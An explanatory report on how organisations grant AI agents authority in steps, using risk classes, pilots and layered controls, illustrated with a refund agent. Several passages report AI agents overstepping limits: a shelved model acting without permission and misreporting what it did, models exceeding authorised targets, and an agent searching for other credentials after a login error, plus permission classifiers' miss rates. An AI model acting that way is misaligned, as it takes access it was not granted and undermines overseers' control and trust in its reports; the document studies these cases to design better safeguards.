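# Limiting AI systems to defined risk classes and extending their authority after pilots

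## What it means to give an AI system authority in steps

Organisations that use AI systems to carry out tasks, not just answer questions, have to decide what each system may do without a person's approval. They can do this in steps, by letting the system act alone first where a mistake would do little harm, recording how it does, and letting it do more if the record is good enough. The same decision comes up each time a system has done well under supervision. For example, if a shop's AI assistant has drafted refunds for a month and the clerks who check its drafts have corrected few of them, the shop has to decide whether the assistant should now pay out refunds itself, and if so, which ones.

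Most of these systems are AI agents, programs that use a language model to plan and then act through software tools, such as by sending a payment or editing a file. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) found no standard definition of the term. It points out that "agent" may refer to a program that merely calls tools or to one that pursues a goal over many steps, and that the two need different tests. A decision about authority therefore has to start from narrower terms than "agent".

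### Capability, authority and autonomy

*Capability* is what a system can do, and *authority* is what the responsible organisation permits it to do. *Autonomy* is how far the system uses its authority without a person approving each action.

In the invented example of the shop's refund agent, capability, authority and autonomy can each change while the other two stay the same. If the shop switches to a newer model that is better at judging photographs of damaged goods, capability rises, but the agent may still propose only the same refunds as before, and a clerk still approves every one. If the shop keeps the old model but lets it propose larger refunds, with the clerk still approving them, only authority grows. If the clerk stops approving each refund, the agent gains autonomy, while its model and refund limit stay the same.

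Published usage is less consistent. In its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), Singapore's technology and media regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes autonomy from "action-space", but it also calls action-space "authority" and "capabilities". The distinction is still useful. In the framework, a coding agent that may search and read any file but write to none has a small action-space and a fair amount of autonomy. Another that may browse the web and modify files, but only with a person's approval at each step, has a larger action-space and less autonomy.

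Confusing capability with authority is the more serious mistake. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, gives the example of a machine whose ability to administer medication does not give it permission to do so in a clinic. Permission depends on the place, the people in it and the supervision available, so a robot might be allowed to work alone in a warehouse but not in a care home.

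An owner can also reduce a system's authority when the system itself has not changed. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) describes a trading agent that its owner tested and approved for live trading under certain assumptions about volatility, liquidity and data quality. A severe market disruption breaks those assumptions. The agent's model, strategy and credentials are the same, but the evidence that justified its authority no longer applies. The owner therefore has grounds to cut its position limits, require approval for each trade or restrict it to making recommendations. Shajari concludes that authority is a reversible state, not a measure of an agent's maturity. He tested the idea with a simulated broker in a single domain, but the argument does not depend on those tests.

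### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the most widely borrowed scale of autonomy for AI agents. It treats autonomy as a design decision, since a developer can choose how much an agent involves its user even when the agent's capabilities and environment are fixed. The five levels are named after the user's role. To demonstrate this choice, the paper gives an agent the same request at each level, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and keeps the model, tools and computer the same.

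| Level | User's role | What the agent does with the request | Control the user must have |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches and summarises pages while the user plans and leads the work | Invoking the agent, or approving its actions beforehand |
| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan, which the user edits, and takes on some of the tasks | Taking over the agent's work at any point |
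| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does most of the work, and asks the user which literature to pursue | Giving detailed feedback, beyond a yes or no |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it needs a login, a key or a sign-off | Approving consequential actions, on conditions the user can set |
| 5 | Observer | Delivers the finished report | An emergency off-switch |

Feng and colleagues define a "user" as whoever issues the request, which may be another AI agent. This matters for safety because a level 4 agent's approver may then be another program, with no person approving its actions. Under the definition of autonomy given above, which depends on a person's approval, such an agent belongs at level 5, where the user only observes.

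Feng and colleagues also propose *autonomy certificates*, which would state the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To obtain one, a developer would submit the agent to an outside body (a government institute, a nonprofit or a company) with an "autonomy case", a structured argument with evidence that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The outside body would test that claim privately before issuing a certificate. A new tool or environment could invalidate the certificate, and the developer would then have to renew it, perhaps through a faster process if the change was minor.

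The proposal would measure an agent's level with an "assisted evaluation". The agent first attempts a set of tasks with no help. If it falls short of a chosen success threshold, a standby user helps a little more in each round until it reaches the threshold, and the least help it needs determines its level. This is a sensible way to learn how much help an agent needs, but it comes closer to measuring capability than the proposal's premise would suggest. A success rate also counts a clumsy report and a deleted database as equal failures, so an agent could reach level 5 and still be a poor candidate for acting alone on important tasks.

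### Risk, and why a level is not enough

*Risk* combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be, and IMDA sorts the features of an agent under these two headings. Access to sensitive data, permission to write as well as read, and actions that are hard to undo all raise the severity. Complicated tasks and contact with untrusted outside systems raise the likelihood. IMDA lists autonomy there as well, on the ground that an agent left to define its own workflow is less predictable. But autonomy seems to raise the severity too, because, as *ARC* points out, a highly autonomous system can do harm at scale before anyone can intervene. Without the clerk, the refund agent misreads no more receipts than before, but every misreading turns into a payment.

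A single level of authority for a whole system is too blunt because the severity of possible harm varies so much between actions. The refund agent might reasonably pay small refunds on its own, prepare large ones for a clerk and never touch a customer's stored bank details. Each of these three groups of actions is a *risk class*, a defined set of actions that carry similar possible harm and follow the same rules for approval and review. To give authority in steps, the organisation opens one risk class to the system, or loosens the rules within one, and leaves the others unchanged.

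A *pilot* is a limited period of real or closely supervised use that an organisation runs to gather evidence for deciding whether to change a system's authority. *Promotion* gives a system more authority within a risk class or moves it into a new class. *Demotion* is the reverse.

None of the scales specifies when to give an agent more authority. Feng and colleagues describe levels 3 and 4, and an autonomy certificate would confirm which of them an agent occupies, but neither specifies what evidence a hospital or bank should have before moving an agent from one to the other. *A Three-Pillar Governance Framework for Safe and Trustworthy AI Agents* (Cheng, Cheng and Siu, 2026) sets out four stages, from agents that only advise to agents that act alone within policy limits. It requires "demonstrated reliability" for each advance but doesn't quantify it. *ARC* goes a little further and calls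 for more supervised hours, fewer interventions and better fallbacks as autonomy rises.

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) identifies this gap and proposes a rule to fill it. The rule grants autonomy skill by skill, based on how often people correct the system's output and on a person's recorded authorisation, and withdraws it automatically when quality drops. Weber and Taneja both work for a company building such a system, and their small trial (40 to 60 prompts in each arm, scored by another language model) measured output quality but did not test the rule. Still, any scale of levels should be checked for the gap they identify.

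### What a good record amounts to

The *failure rate* is the number of failures divided by the *exposure*, which is the number of cases, miles or hours in which the failure could have occurred. Exposure is easy to inflate. A car that has covered a thousand miles of empty motorway has had almost no exposure to pedestrians, so its spotless record with pedestrians is little evidence that it is safe around them.

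Even if failures are counted honestly, the failure rate in a pilot is only an estimate of the rate in later use. Suppose a system handles 300 cases without a failure. A system that fails in 1 of every 100 cases on average would also do this about one time in twenty, by luck. So the pilot cannot exclude, at 95% confidence, a true failure rate of about 1 in 100. This is the pilot's *upper bound*, the highest failure rate still compatible with its results at the stated confidence. A short formula gives the upper bound for any pilot without failures.

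The upper bound is the number to compare with the *tolerated rate*, the highest rate of a given failure that the deciding body has said it will accept. Three hundred clean cases may be plenty if the failure is a badly worded reply, but they are close to useless if it is a death.

### Where the idea comes from

Scales of automation predate today's AI systems. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, studied the remote control of underwater vehicles and their manipulators and set out ten levels of automation, from a person doing everything to a machine performing the whole task without direction. The levels described a designer's options, and Sheridan and Verplank did not expect the highest to be achievable soon. For the near term they favoured modest computer assistance, with people keeping at least the higher-level planning, partly because unreliable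 equipment is so costly under the sea.

SAE International, an engineering body that writes vehicle standards, defined similar stages for cars in 2014, with six levels from no automation to full automation. Cheng and colleagues cite driving as the model for their stages. But the SAE levels classify who or what is driving, and building a car to the level 4 description does not make it safe enough for that level.

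Drug testing is the closer precedent for requiring a system to pass one step before starting the next. A new drug is given first to a small group, mainly to establish safety and dose, then to a larger group to see whether it appears to work, and then to patients in large comparative trials. A regulator then decides whether doctors may prescribe it. Each phase exposes more people to the drug, and its results have to justify moving to the next. The analogy is imperfect because an AI system's model, tools and instructions often change after approval, while a drug's molecule does not.

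### The case for steps, and two objections to it

The main argument for moving in steps is that it limits harm while an organisation learns what it could not find out before using the system. IMDA notes that some failures, particularly among several agents working together, may appear only over time and under realistic conditions. It recommends initially restricting users, tools and connected systems to control how much is at risk in the meantime.

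Singapore's Government Technology Agency, GovTech, has introduced coding agents in steps since October 2025. The first phase was limited to its own staff and to systems outside critical infrastructure, and it did not allow connections to external tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for such connections. During that phase, GovTech built central logging and tested controls for the external connections. It also learned, for example, that approvers needed relief from constant requests. It has since begun extending the agents to developers in other agencies and plans to include contractors later. However, IMDA's account gives no failure rate that the first phase had to meet, so the case is a better example of limiting exposure than of using evidence to decide when to expand.

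Giving an AI system authority in steps resembles how firms extend trust to new employees, but Shajari gives a reason not to rely too heavily on the comparison. Employees with formal permission to do something often hold back because it would be improper in the circumstances or could hurt their careers. Organisations rely on that restraint without writing it down, and they cannot assume it in software. An agent's limits therefore have to prevent actions that an employee's own judgment would otherwise prevent.

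The first objection to extending authority in steps is that it delays the benefits of systems that are already good enough to act alone. Some systems may be in that position now. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, describes a "deployment overhang", meaning that models could handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice. The supporting figure is an estimate by METR, an organisation that measures AI capabilities, that Claude Opus 4.5 succeeds half the time at tasks that take a person nearly five hours. This is weaker support than it sounds, because the estimate measures capability and does not show what happens when the model fails.

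A better version of the objection is that waiting can be dangerous too, because supervision is often poor. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask users by default to approve commands one at a time, and they approved 97% of the requests. Anthropic then paid 1,053 testers to work with the tool and, partway through each session, replaced one request with a plainly dangerous command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the testers stopped the command 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers who had already seen 50 or more requests stopped only about 5%. The company was testing its own product, and testers whose own code isn't at risk may be more careless than working developers. Even so, the gap is wide enough that it is hard to assume that having a person approve every action is safer than giving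 the system more autonomy.

The same experiment strengthens the second objection, that a clean pilot creates false confidence. If reviewers approve most things with little scrutiny, the log will contain few corrections whether the system is good or bad. Weber and Taneja concede that under their own rule, a low correction rate may mean only that the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend occasionally planting known errors to find out. IMDA also warns, according to Fintech News Singapore, that users may over-trust systems that have performed reliably in the past. A small pilot can also finish without errors because the failure that matters most has not had time to occur.

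The strength of either objection depends on the harm in question. A shop that wrongly refuses a refund can pay it the next day, so delay in extending the AI's authority probably hurts the shop more than such errors do. Driverless cars and the AI prescription renewals in Utah's pilot can cause irreversible harm, but so rarely that even a long pilot may never record a case.

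## Dividing actions into risk classes

An organisation must define the steps before it can give a system authority in steps. It lists the actions the system could take, rates the harm each could do, groups actions with similar ratings, and names any it will never delegate.

The shop's refund agent, for example, receives 20,000 requests a month. For each one, it reads the customer's message, looks up the order and checks whether the warehouse has confirmed the return. It then pays the refund, refuses it or escalates the request to a clerk.

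### Listing and rating the actions

The list of actions to classify should come from the agent's tools and logins, because a job description leaves too much out. An agent whose job is "handles refunds" may have a login for looking up orders that also lets it edit an address or change the bank account that receives the money.

Each entry also has to specify what the action applies to, because edits that look alike can have different effects. Microsoft's *Define risk-based autonomy and action boundaries*, a training unit on coding agents, notes that changing a README file, which only describes a project, has little effect, while changing the files that control automated testing and release affects everything the team ships.

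The organisation then rates each entry on how severe a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it, how many people it would affect, how long it would take someone to notice, and how easily an outsider could cause it deliberately. Here is how the shop might rate five of the refund agent's actions.

| Action | Severity of a bad mistake | Can anyone undo it? | Who suffers | When someone notices | Openness to manipulation |
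|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | Slight, unless the details leak | Nothing to undo | One customer | Perhaps never | Low |
| Message a customer | A false promise, or another customer's details | No | One or two customers | When someone complains | High: the agent is answering a stranger's text |
| Refund up to $500 with a confirmed return | Up to $500 | Only if the customer pays it back | The shop | When the shop checks its accounts | Moderate: a thief also has to fool the warehouse |
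| Refund a larger sum, or without a return | No fixed limit | Only if the customer pays it back | The shop | Perhaps never | High: the customer's word may be the only evidence |
| Change a payout account | All later refunds go to a thief | The account, but not the money | The customer and the shop | When a refund fails to arrive | High |

It is easy to overrate how reversible an action is, because undoing it may not undo its effects. A shop that finds its payout account has been changed can restore the old one in a minute, but that doesn't bring back money already sent to the new one. IMDA warns that a change may also be hard to reverse because it creates obligations to other people, as a contract or a sale does. It contrasts an agent that can rebook a meeting it scheduled at the wrong time with one that sends emails outside the organisation.

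In one of IMDA's case studies, Dayos, a Singapore company that sells automation software, uses an agent to handle its internal IT requests. Before launch, the company scored every type of request on severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent resolves the lowest tier without an engineer (60% of requests, including password resets). In the middle tier (30%, including corrections to the links between systems), it proposes a fix and an engineer has to approve it. It doesn't touch the top tier (10%, including security changes). Openness to manipulation also deserves its own rating.

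A password reset is harmless when the right employee requests it, but it can also give an impostor access to that employee's account, and a second reset can't undo whatever the impostor has read in the meantime. Dayos has the user confirm each proposed action and a reviewer audit a sample biweekly, but the user may be the impostor, and the audit may come too late. Dayos may well check identities in a way the case study doesn't mention, but its three questions would not have led anyone to add that check.

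IMDA recommends two techniques, threat modelling and taint tracing. In threat modelling, a security team writes out the steps an attacker might take to compromise the system. In taint tracing, the team follows untrusted data through the system to see where it can go. Every refund request begins with text that a stranger wrote, so the shop should expect to find that this text can influence nearly everything the agent does.

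### Why the worst credible outcome sets the class

An action's risk class should match the worst outcome the action could credibly cause, even if the typical mistake is trivial. Suppose an agent sends 1,000 faulty messages. In 999 of them, the customer gets the wrong delivery date, which takes a clerk a few minutes to correct. The other gives a woman's new address to a former partner from whom she is hiding. Averaged over 1,000 messages, even this harm looks minor, so a class based on the average might let the agent send all of them unchecked.

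The shop also can't calculate an average outcome before the pilot, because nobody knows yet how often each kind of mistake happens. The worst outcome depends mostly on what the agent can reach and how much it can spend, and the shop can establish both on the first day. Fraud makes averages even less useful, because a thief who finds wording that gets refunds approved will use it on the most expensive claim the class allows.

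Without the word "credible", every action could end up in the top class, since even a $20 refund could in theory pay for a crime. A workable test is whether someone can write down the steps from the action to the harm, assuming only access the system really has and kinds of mistakes or attacks that have happened somewhere before. People will still disagree about borderline cases, so the organisation should record who decided them and why.

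### The refund agent's classes

On these grounds, the shop divides the requests into three classes and excludes one action altogether.

| Class | What it contains | Requests a month | Most the shop can lose on one mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Refunds up to $50 with a confirmed return | 12,000 | $50 |
| 2 | Refunds from $50 to $500 with a confirmed return | 6,000 | $500 |
| 3 | Larger refunds, and all refunds without a confirmed return | 2,000 | No fixed limit |
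| Never delegated | Changing a customer's payout account | Not a refund request | All later refunds to that customer |

Classes 1 and 2 differ only in the amount. Class 3 mixes requests that are risky for different reasons. A $2,000 refund is risky because of its size, while a $15 refund for a lost parcel is risky because the customer's word may be the only evidence. The shop might eventually want to separate them, but it would gain little by doing so while clerks decide both.

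A mistake in changing a customer's payout account would send all of that customer's later refunds to the wrong account, including those a clerk had carefully approved, so capping the agent's own refunds would not contain the loss. Customers seldom change their accounts, so keeping a person in charge of these changes adds little work for the shop.

An action should also be labeled "never" only if good performance by the agent wouldn't change the decision. Dayos keeps its agent away from security changes for now but plans to reconsider some of them as safeguards improve, so for those the label would be "not yet". The shop's rule on payout accounts holds however well the agent performs, so its pilot needn't collect evidence about it. If the shop would reconsider after a good year, it should put the action in class 3 and say that the rule could change.

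### Classes of systems and classes of actions

Laws and regulators often use "class" or "tier" for a category of whole systems. The European Union's AI Act has four tiers, based on what a system is for. It bans a few uses, such as social scoring, and imposes heavy duties on high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants. It requires disclosures for some other systems, including chatbots, and little or nothing for the rest. Medical device rules also classify products by their purpose and the danger they pose to patients. In the United States, an elastic bandage is in class I and an implanted pacemaker in class III. These categories determine what a company must do before and after it sells a product, but not which of a system's actions need a person's approval.

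A system's legal tier can be a poor guide to the risk of its individual actions. The refund agent probably falls into one of the AI Act's lower tiers, yet it might have access to an action the shop considers too dangerous to delegate. A recruitment system in the high-risk tier may also book interview rooms, which it can surely do alone. The organisation still has to fit its classes of action within its legal duties, which no pilot result can waive.

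Companies also classify whole systems internally. IMDA describes how the drug company MSD assigns its agents to five levels of agency. Agents at the lower levels get a quick review, those in the middle go through an impact assessment, and those at the higher levels go to the company's technical architects and, where appropriate, for testing. This is a sensible way to allocate reviewers' time, but a reviewer who approves an agent still has to decide what it may do unsupervised.

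### Three published schemes compared

Two recent frameworks and Microsoft's training unit give organisations more specific help with classifying agents or their actions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) proposes a scoring system for whole agents. It is different from the proposal for robots also called *ARC*. Microsoft's unit sorts a coding agent's actions into four levels, and IMDA's framework lists factors to weigh.

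| Scheme | What it rates | How the ratings combine | What it leaves to judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | A whole agent, from 1 to 3 on each of twelve dimensions, plus its level of autonomy | The highest rating sets one of three tiers | Every individual score |
| Microsoft | The actions of a coding agent, from low to critical | No formula; each level has its own controls | Where to put any action that isn't among the examples |
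| IMDA | A proposed use of an agent, by factors that affect severity and likelihood | No rule | The weight of each factor, and how much remaining risk to accept |

Liu and colleagues designed their rule so that low scores elsewhere cannot offset one serious risk, the same principle as classifying by the worst credible outcome. Their example of a decision support system averages only 1.42, but its score of 3 for data sensitivity puts it in the top tier. It scores 3 because some such systems use medical or financial records.

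The rule does little to sort whole agents by risk, however. Of the seven types of agent that Liu and colleagues score as illustrations, four are in the top tier and three in the middle. None is low risk, not even a tool that suggests the next line of code, because a single score of 2 takes an agent out of the bottom tier. Their formula also includes the average score, which never helps to separate medium risk from low, although they say it does. An agent with a 1 on every dimension averages exactly 1, and any higher score already takes it out of the bottom tier.

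The scores depend heavily on who assigns them, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. In their own example, an agent that executes payments and purchases gets a 1 for "action authority", the score for systems that only read or advise. Their rubric gives a 3 for full authority to execute transactions, and a 3 would move this agent from the middle tier to the top. The refund agent could therefore be placed in either tier, depending on who scores it.

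Microsoft's levels are closer to what a pilot needs because they apply to actions. A coding agent may change documentation and formatting on its own. It may update outside code the project relies on, but only through automated checks and a proposal others can inspect. Changes to infrastructure need explicit approval from the people responsible for those files. At the critical level, which covers releasing software to users and reading the passwords of live systems, the team must also name reviewers and keep evidence for an audit.

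The weak point is the example of how to apply these levels. In it, the agent writes a plan with a risk rating, and a script carries out the plan without approval if the rating is "low". An agent that misjudges a change, or has picked up a malicious instruction from something it read, could in effect approve its own work. Elsewhere in the same unit, Microsoft recommends treating any change to certain folders as high risk by default. This rule is better because a simple program can check which folders a change affects without relying on the agent.

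IMDA's guidance covers factors that a table of actions would miss, such as how much error a line of business can tolerate, whether an agent remembers sensitive data between sessions, and how much an organisation can observe of an agent that a vendor operates. But it gives the shop no clear answer about refunds. It lists payments among the irreversible actions that may need a person's approval, which on a strict reading would include a $10 refund. It also describes agents that need approval only for payments above a set amount, as in the shop's classes.

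Like IMDA, Liu and colleagues count autonomy as a source of risk, and they automatically place every agent whose user only observes in the top tier. That is reasonable for deciding how closely to inspect an existing agent, but circular for deciding how much autonomy to allow, because a harmless action would become high risk once the agent could take it alone. For that second decision, the class should depend on the harm an action could do, and the organisation can then choose the autonomy to suit the class.

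### Risk matrices and limits on loss

Many organisations would rate actions with a *risk matrix*, a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other and a priority in each cell. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that these grids can give the smaller of two risks the higher priority.

*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) repeats one of his examples, in which an ounce of fuel spills five times an hour in one place and 10 pounds leak once a week in another. Under a US military standard, both events would arguably get the highest rating for frequency. The one-ounce spill has negligible severity, so its overall rating is medium, while the 10-pound leak rates high. But the one-ounce spills add up to 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much fuel as the higher-rated leak.

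A better-drawn grid reduces such errors but doesn't eliminate them. Eight to Late's *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009), a blog post for project managers, explains why. If risk is likelihood multiplied by severity, points with equal risk lie on a curve. The grid's cells are rectangles, so their edges can't follow that curve, and some points in a "medium" cell will always carry less risk than some in a "low" one.

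Cox therefore asked only for some minimum standards. For example, every risk in the top category should be greater than every risk in the bottom category, and a gradual increase in both likelihood and severity should not move a risk straight from the bottom category to the top. Eight to Late explains that only one colouring of a three-by-three grid satisfies both conditions: low risk in the left column and bottom row, high risk in the top right corner, and medium risk everywhere else.

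Even that grid misranks risks. If both scales run from 0 to 1 and are divided into equal thirds, a risk with a likelihood of 0.9 and a severity of 0.3 falls in a low cell, and one with 0.4 on each scale falls in a medium cell. But likelihood times severity is 0.27 for the "low" risk and 0.16 for the "medium" one.

Cox calculated that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10%. They can do worse than chance if frequent harms tend to be small and rare harms large. The refund agent roughly fits this pattern, because it makes thousands of small payments and occasionally a very large one.

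One response is to replace vague labels with quantities. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* allows fully quantitative bands, and suggests that one matrix can cover different kinds of loss if an organisation can express them all in common terms, such as money. Using quantities partly answers another of Cox's objections, that different people may rate the same risk in opposite ways, because people are less likely to disagree about whether a loss is "over $500" than about whether it is "severe". But a matrix with quantitative bands still sorts risks into rectangular cells, so it can still rank them in the wrong order.

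A better response is that risk classes don't have to rank anything. The shop mainly needs to know that class 1 can't cost more than it is prepared to lose, and it can work this out from a limit on each refund:

worst loss = largest loss per action × actions per day × days until someone notices

Class 1 has 12,000 requests a month, or about 400 a day, at up to $50 each. The shop could lose $600,000 before anyone notices if it checks its accounts once a month, or $20,000 if it checks every day. Class 2 has about 200 requests a day at up to $500 each, so the shop could lose $3 million with monthly checks or $100,000 with daily checks.

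These are upper limits that no plausible fault would reach, because the agent would have to pay every request wrongly and at the maximum amount. Their advantage is that they don't require a guess about the failure rate. However, they depend on the number of requests, which an attacker could increase, so the shop also needs software outside the agent to cap each day's total payments. None of the three published schemes directly rates how long a mistake goes unnoticed, even though shortening that time may be the cheapest way to make a class safer.

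Limits of this kind work less well for harms other than financial loss. A clinic can cap the number of patients that an AI system handles before a doctor reviews its decisions, but even one death may be more than the clinic would accept, so it has to keep cases that could be fatal out of the class. Utah's prescription pilot tries to do this with a list of permitted medicines, and operators of driverless cars do it by restricting where and in what conditions the cars drive.

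### Three hard cases

Small actions can add up to a large loss. Suppose the refund agent misreads the shop's policy and adds $5 for postage to every class 1 refund. Customers have no reason to complain, and a clerk who looks at any one refund will see nothing alarming, but the shop loses $60,000 a month. A clerk who misread the policy the same way would have made the mistake only on the refunds they handled.

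Customers can exploit the same weakness by splitting a $400 claim into eight claims of $50. The shop can prevent this by classifying each request by the running total for that customer and order, so that a second $50 claim counts as $100 and falls into class 2. To catch the postage error, the shop instead needs to compare total refunds regularly with the value of the returned goods. Liu and colleagues include a dimension for harm that accumulates, but they give their example payments agent the lowest possible score on it.

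A harmless step may also be part of a harmful sequence. The shop's strictest rule is that the refund agent can't change a payout account, but suppose the shop lets it update a customer's email address. A thief who poses as the customer could ask for that update, use the new address to reset the password on the shop's website, and then change the payout account there. This can also happen without a thief. IMDA gives the example of an agent that invents an inventory figure, which leads to orders that are far too large or too small later in the supply chain.

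It is usually better to break the sequence at one point than to put each step in the class of the worst thing it makes possible. A shop that consistently classified steps that way would soon have almost everything in its top class, because even an order lookup can help a thief sound convincing. To break the sequence, the website could, for instance, require confirmation from the old email address before it accepts a new payout account. The agent could then go on updating email addresses. If the shop can't change its website, it should put the email address in the same class as the payout account and not let the agent change either.

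The hardest cases depend on facts missing from the system's records. A "confirmed return" may mean only that the warehouse has scanned the parcel, which it will open a few days later. If a customer sends back a box with a brick in it, a request that belongs in class 3 then goes into class 1 or 2. A more capable model wouldn't help, because no record available to the agent shows what is in the box. The consequences can be far worse in medicine, where a prescription renewal that is routine for most patients may be dangerous for one who has become pregnant and has not yet told her doctor.

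The shop could count a return as confirmed only after someone has opened the parcel, but honest customers would then wait longer for their money. Alternatively, it could keep the quick scan and immediately open a random sample of parcels to find out how often the scan is misleading. If the warehouse record is missing or contradictory, the request should go into the higher risk class. The agent should not use the customer's message in place of the record, because a dishonest customer would write whatever gets the refund paid.

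The dollar limits are more reliable than the return check because the shop always knows how much it is about to pay. If a customer sends back a box with a brick in it, the shop can lose $500 on a class 2 refund, but not $5,000.

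## Keeping the system inside its class

A risk class limits harm only if something other than the system's own judgement enforces it. The shop can instruct the refund agent to pay no more than $50 without a clerk, and the agent will probably comply nearly every time. But the agent also judges whether each payment complies, so a single misreading can lead it to issue a $5,000 refund and conclude that the refund is within the limit. The shop can be sure of losing at most $50 per mistake in class 1 only if separate software blocks larger payments, whatever the agent concludes.

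OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Astra shows why instructions alone are a weak limit. OpenAI shelved the model in September 2026, a month before its planned release. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model fell short in "staying within scope and authorization" and in how it told users what it had done (Otago Daily Times, *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns*). The Wall Street Journal reported that the model went ahead with tasks without asking permission and sometimes tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, according to CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*.

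An earlier version, GPT-6 Astra, had done well on a related test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* describes giving models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond their authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, without the safeguards OpenAI uses in its products, did so in 48% of cases, and GPT-6 Astra in none. These are the company's own results, and the tests that GPT-6.1 failed may have been different. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra nearly two months after shelving its predecessor, but Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) doesn't report how well the new version stays within its authorised scope. An organisation that relies on a model's restraint may get more or less of it with each update, whereas a spending limit in the payment software works the same way for every version.

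### Layers of enforcement

The most basic limit is on what the agent's logins and tools can do. If the refund agent's login can't change payout accounts, no customer message can get the agent to change one. Shajari recommends default deny, under which the software refuses any consequential action that the owner hasn't explicitly permitted. This blocks actions that nobody thought to forbid, but it doesn't prevent misuse of a permitted tool. For example, an agent with an unrestricted refund tool can still pay $5,000 when only $50 is due.

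Permissions are often broader than they look. Microsoft gives the example of an agent whose job is to summarise recent changes to a project, and which may use only Git, the program that records those changes. But Git can also delete or publish work, so the login the agent uses for Git should be read-only. The organisation also has to prevent the agent from getting access to other logins. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that met a login error partway through a task and began looking for other credentials instead of asking for permission.

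Fixed rules check the details of each action. For class 1, a short program outside the agent can confirm that the refund is no more than $50, that the customer's total refunds for the order are also within that limit, and that the warehouse has recorded a return. The program should take these facts from the shop's records, not from the agent. These rules stop refunds that belong in another class, but they don't catch a refund that meets every condition and is still wrong, such as $40 for an item that cost $30.

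The program has to run these checks at the moment of payment, because the limits may have changed since the agent made its decision. Shajari describes a trade that is approved and then waits in a queue while the owner's system cuts the agent's trading limit. Software that treats every queued trade as approved would still carry it out. His design gives each approval a version number, and the last check before the trade rejects any approval whose number is out of date. Likewise, if the shop withdraws class 2 from the refund agent at noon, a $300 refund that the agent approved at 11:59 but that hasn't been paid should go to a clerk.

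Caps on the number or total value of actions catch errors that are individually small. Suppose class 1 refunds average $20, so the agent pays out about $8,000 on a normal day. A daily cap of $12,000 leaves room for busy days and lowers the shop's maximum daily loss from $20,000 to $12,000. Once the agent reaches the cap, clerks handle the remaining requests. The cap would interrupt a fault that paid every customer twice, but only after much of the money had gone. It would miss the $5 postage error, because an extra $5 on each of 400 refunds brings the day's total to only $10,000.

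A person approving payments can catch mistakes that no rule anticipates. A clerk might notice that a customer's photograph shows a different product. But clerks are expensive and can become careless, so the shop should require their approval only for class 3. Clerks should see the amount, order and account recorded in the payment software. GPT-6.1 Astra sometimes misreported its own actions, and a clerk who reads only an agent's summary could approve a payment different from the one that goes out.

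The last layer combines a kill switch, which stops the agent, with rollback, which reverses what it has already done. They can limit the damage from errors that every other layer missed, but only once someone notices. The switch should cancel the agent's logins and freeze any queued payments, because a message telling the agent to stop works only if the agent complies. At about 17 class 1 refunds an hour, an hour's delay costs the shop at most $850, and a week's delay could cost $84,000 even with the daily cap. Rollback can correct the shop's records but may not recover money already paid out. The shop also needs enough clerks to take over, or a manager may hesitate to use the switch.

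Multiple layers of checks help less if they share a source of error. If a rule and a clerk each miss one bad refund in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, together they miss one in a hundred. But the rule and the clerk both rely on the same warehouse scan, so both are likely to approve a refund for a returned box with a brick in it.

### Automated permission checks

Fixed rules suit the refund agent because the shop can express most of the agent's authority in dollars and records. But a coding agent's authority comes largely from loosely worded requests. A developer who asks it to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a project's code) may want it to delete only the copies on one computer, not the ones colleagues share. Asking for approval each time would settle the question, but Anthropic found that 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started in a mode that bypasses approval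 prompts.

Auto mode replaces most of these prompts with an automated permission check. The check immediately allows actions that only read or search, as well as edits inside the project's folder, which developers can usually reverse. Most other actions go to a classifier, a separate language model that judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. The classifier's first stage makes a quick yes-or-no decision and leans towards blocking. A slower second stage re-examines only the actions that the first stage flagged and allows those it judges acceptable.

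The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. When it blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try a safer approach. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, the software hands control back to a person, or ends the session if nobody is available.

A check of this kind has a *miss rate*, the share of dangerous actions it allows, and a *false-alarm rate*, the share of harmless actions it blocks. Anthropic measured a miss rate of 17% on 52 real actions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted, and 5.7% on 1,000 artificial attempts to send data to outsiders. The false-alarm rate was 0.4% on 10,000 real actions from sessions by Anthropic employees.

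Anthropic's 17% miss rate is the share of dangerous actions that slip through, so the number missed depends on how many the agent attempts. If 100 of its 10,000 actions are dangerous, about 17 would slip through, not 1,700.

| In 10,000 actions, 100 of them dangerous | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous actions allowed | 7 | 17 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 842 | 40 |

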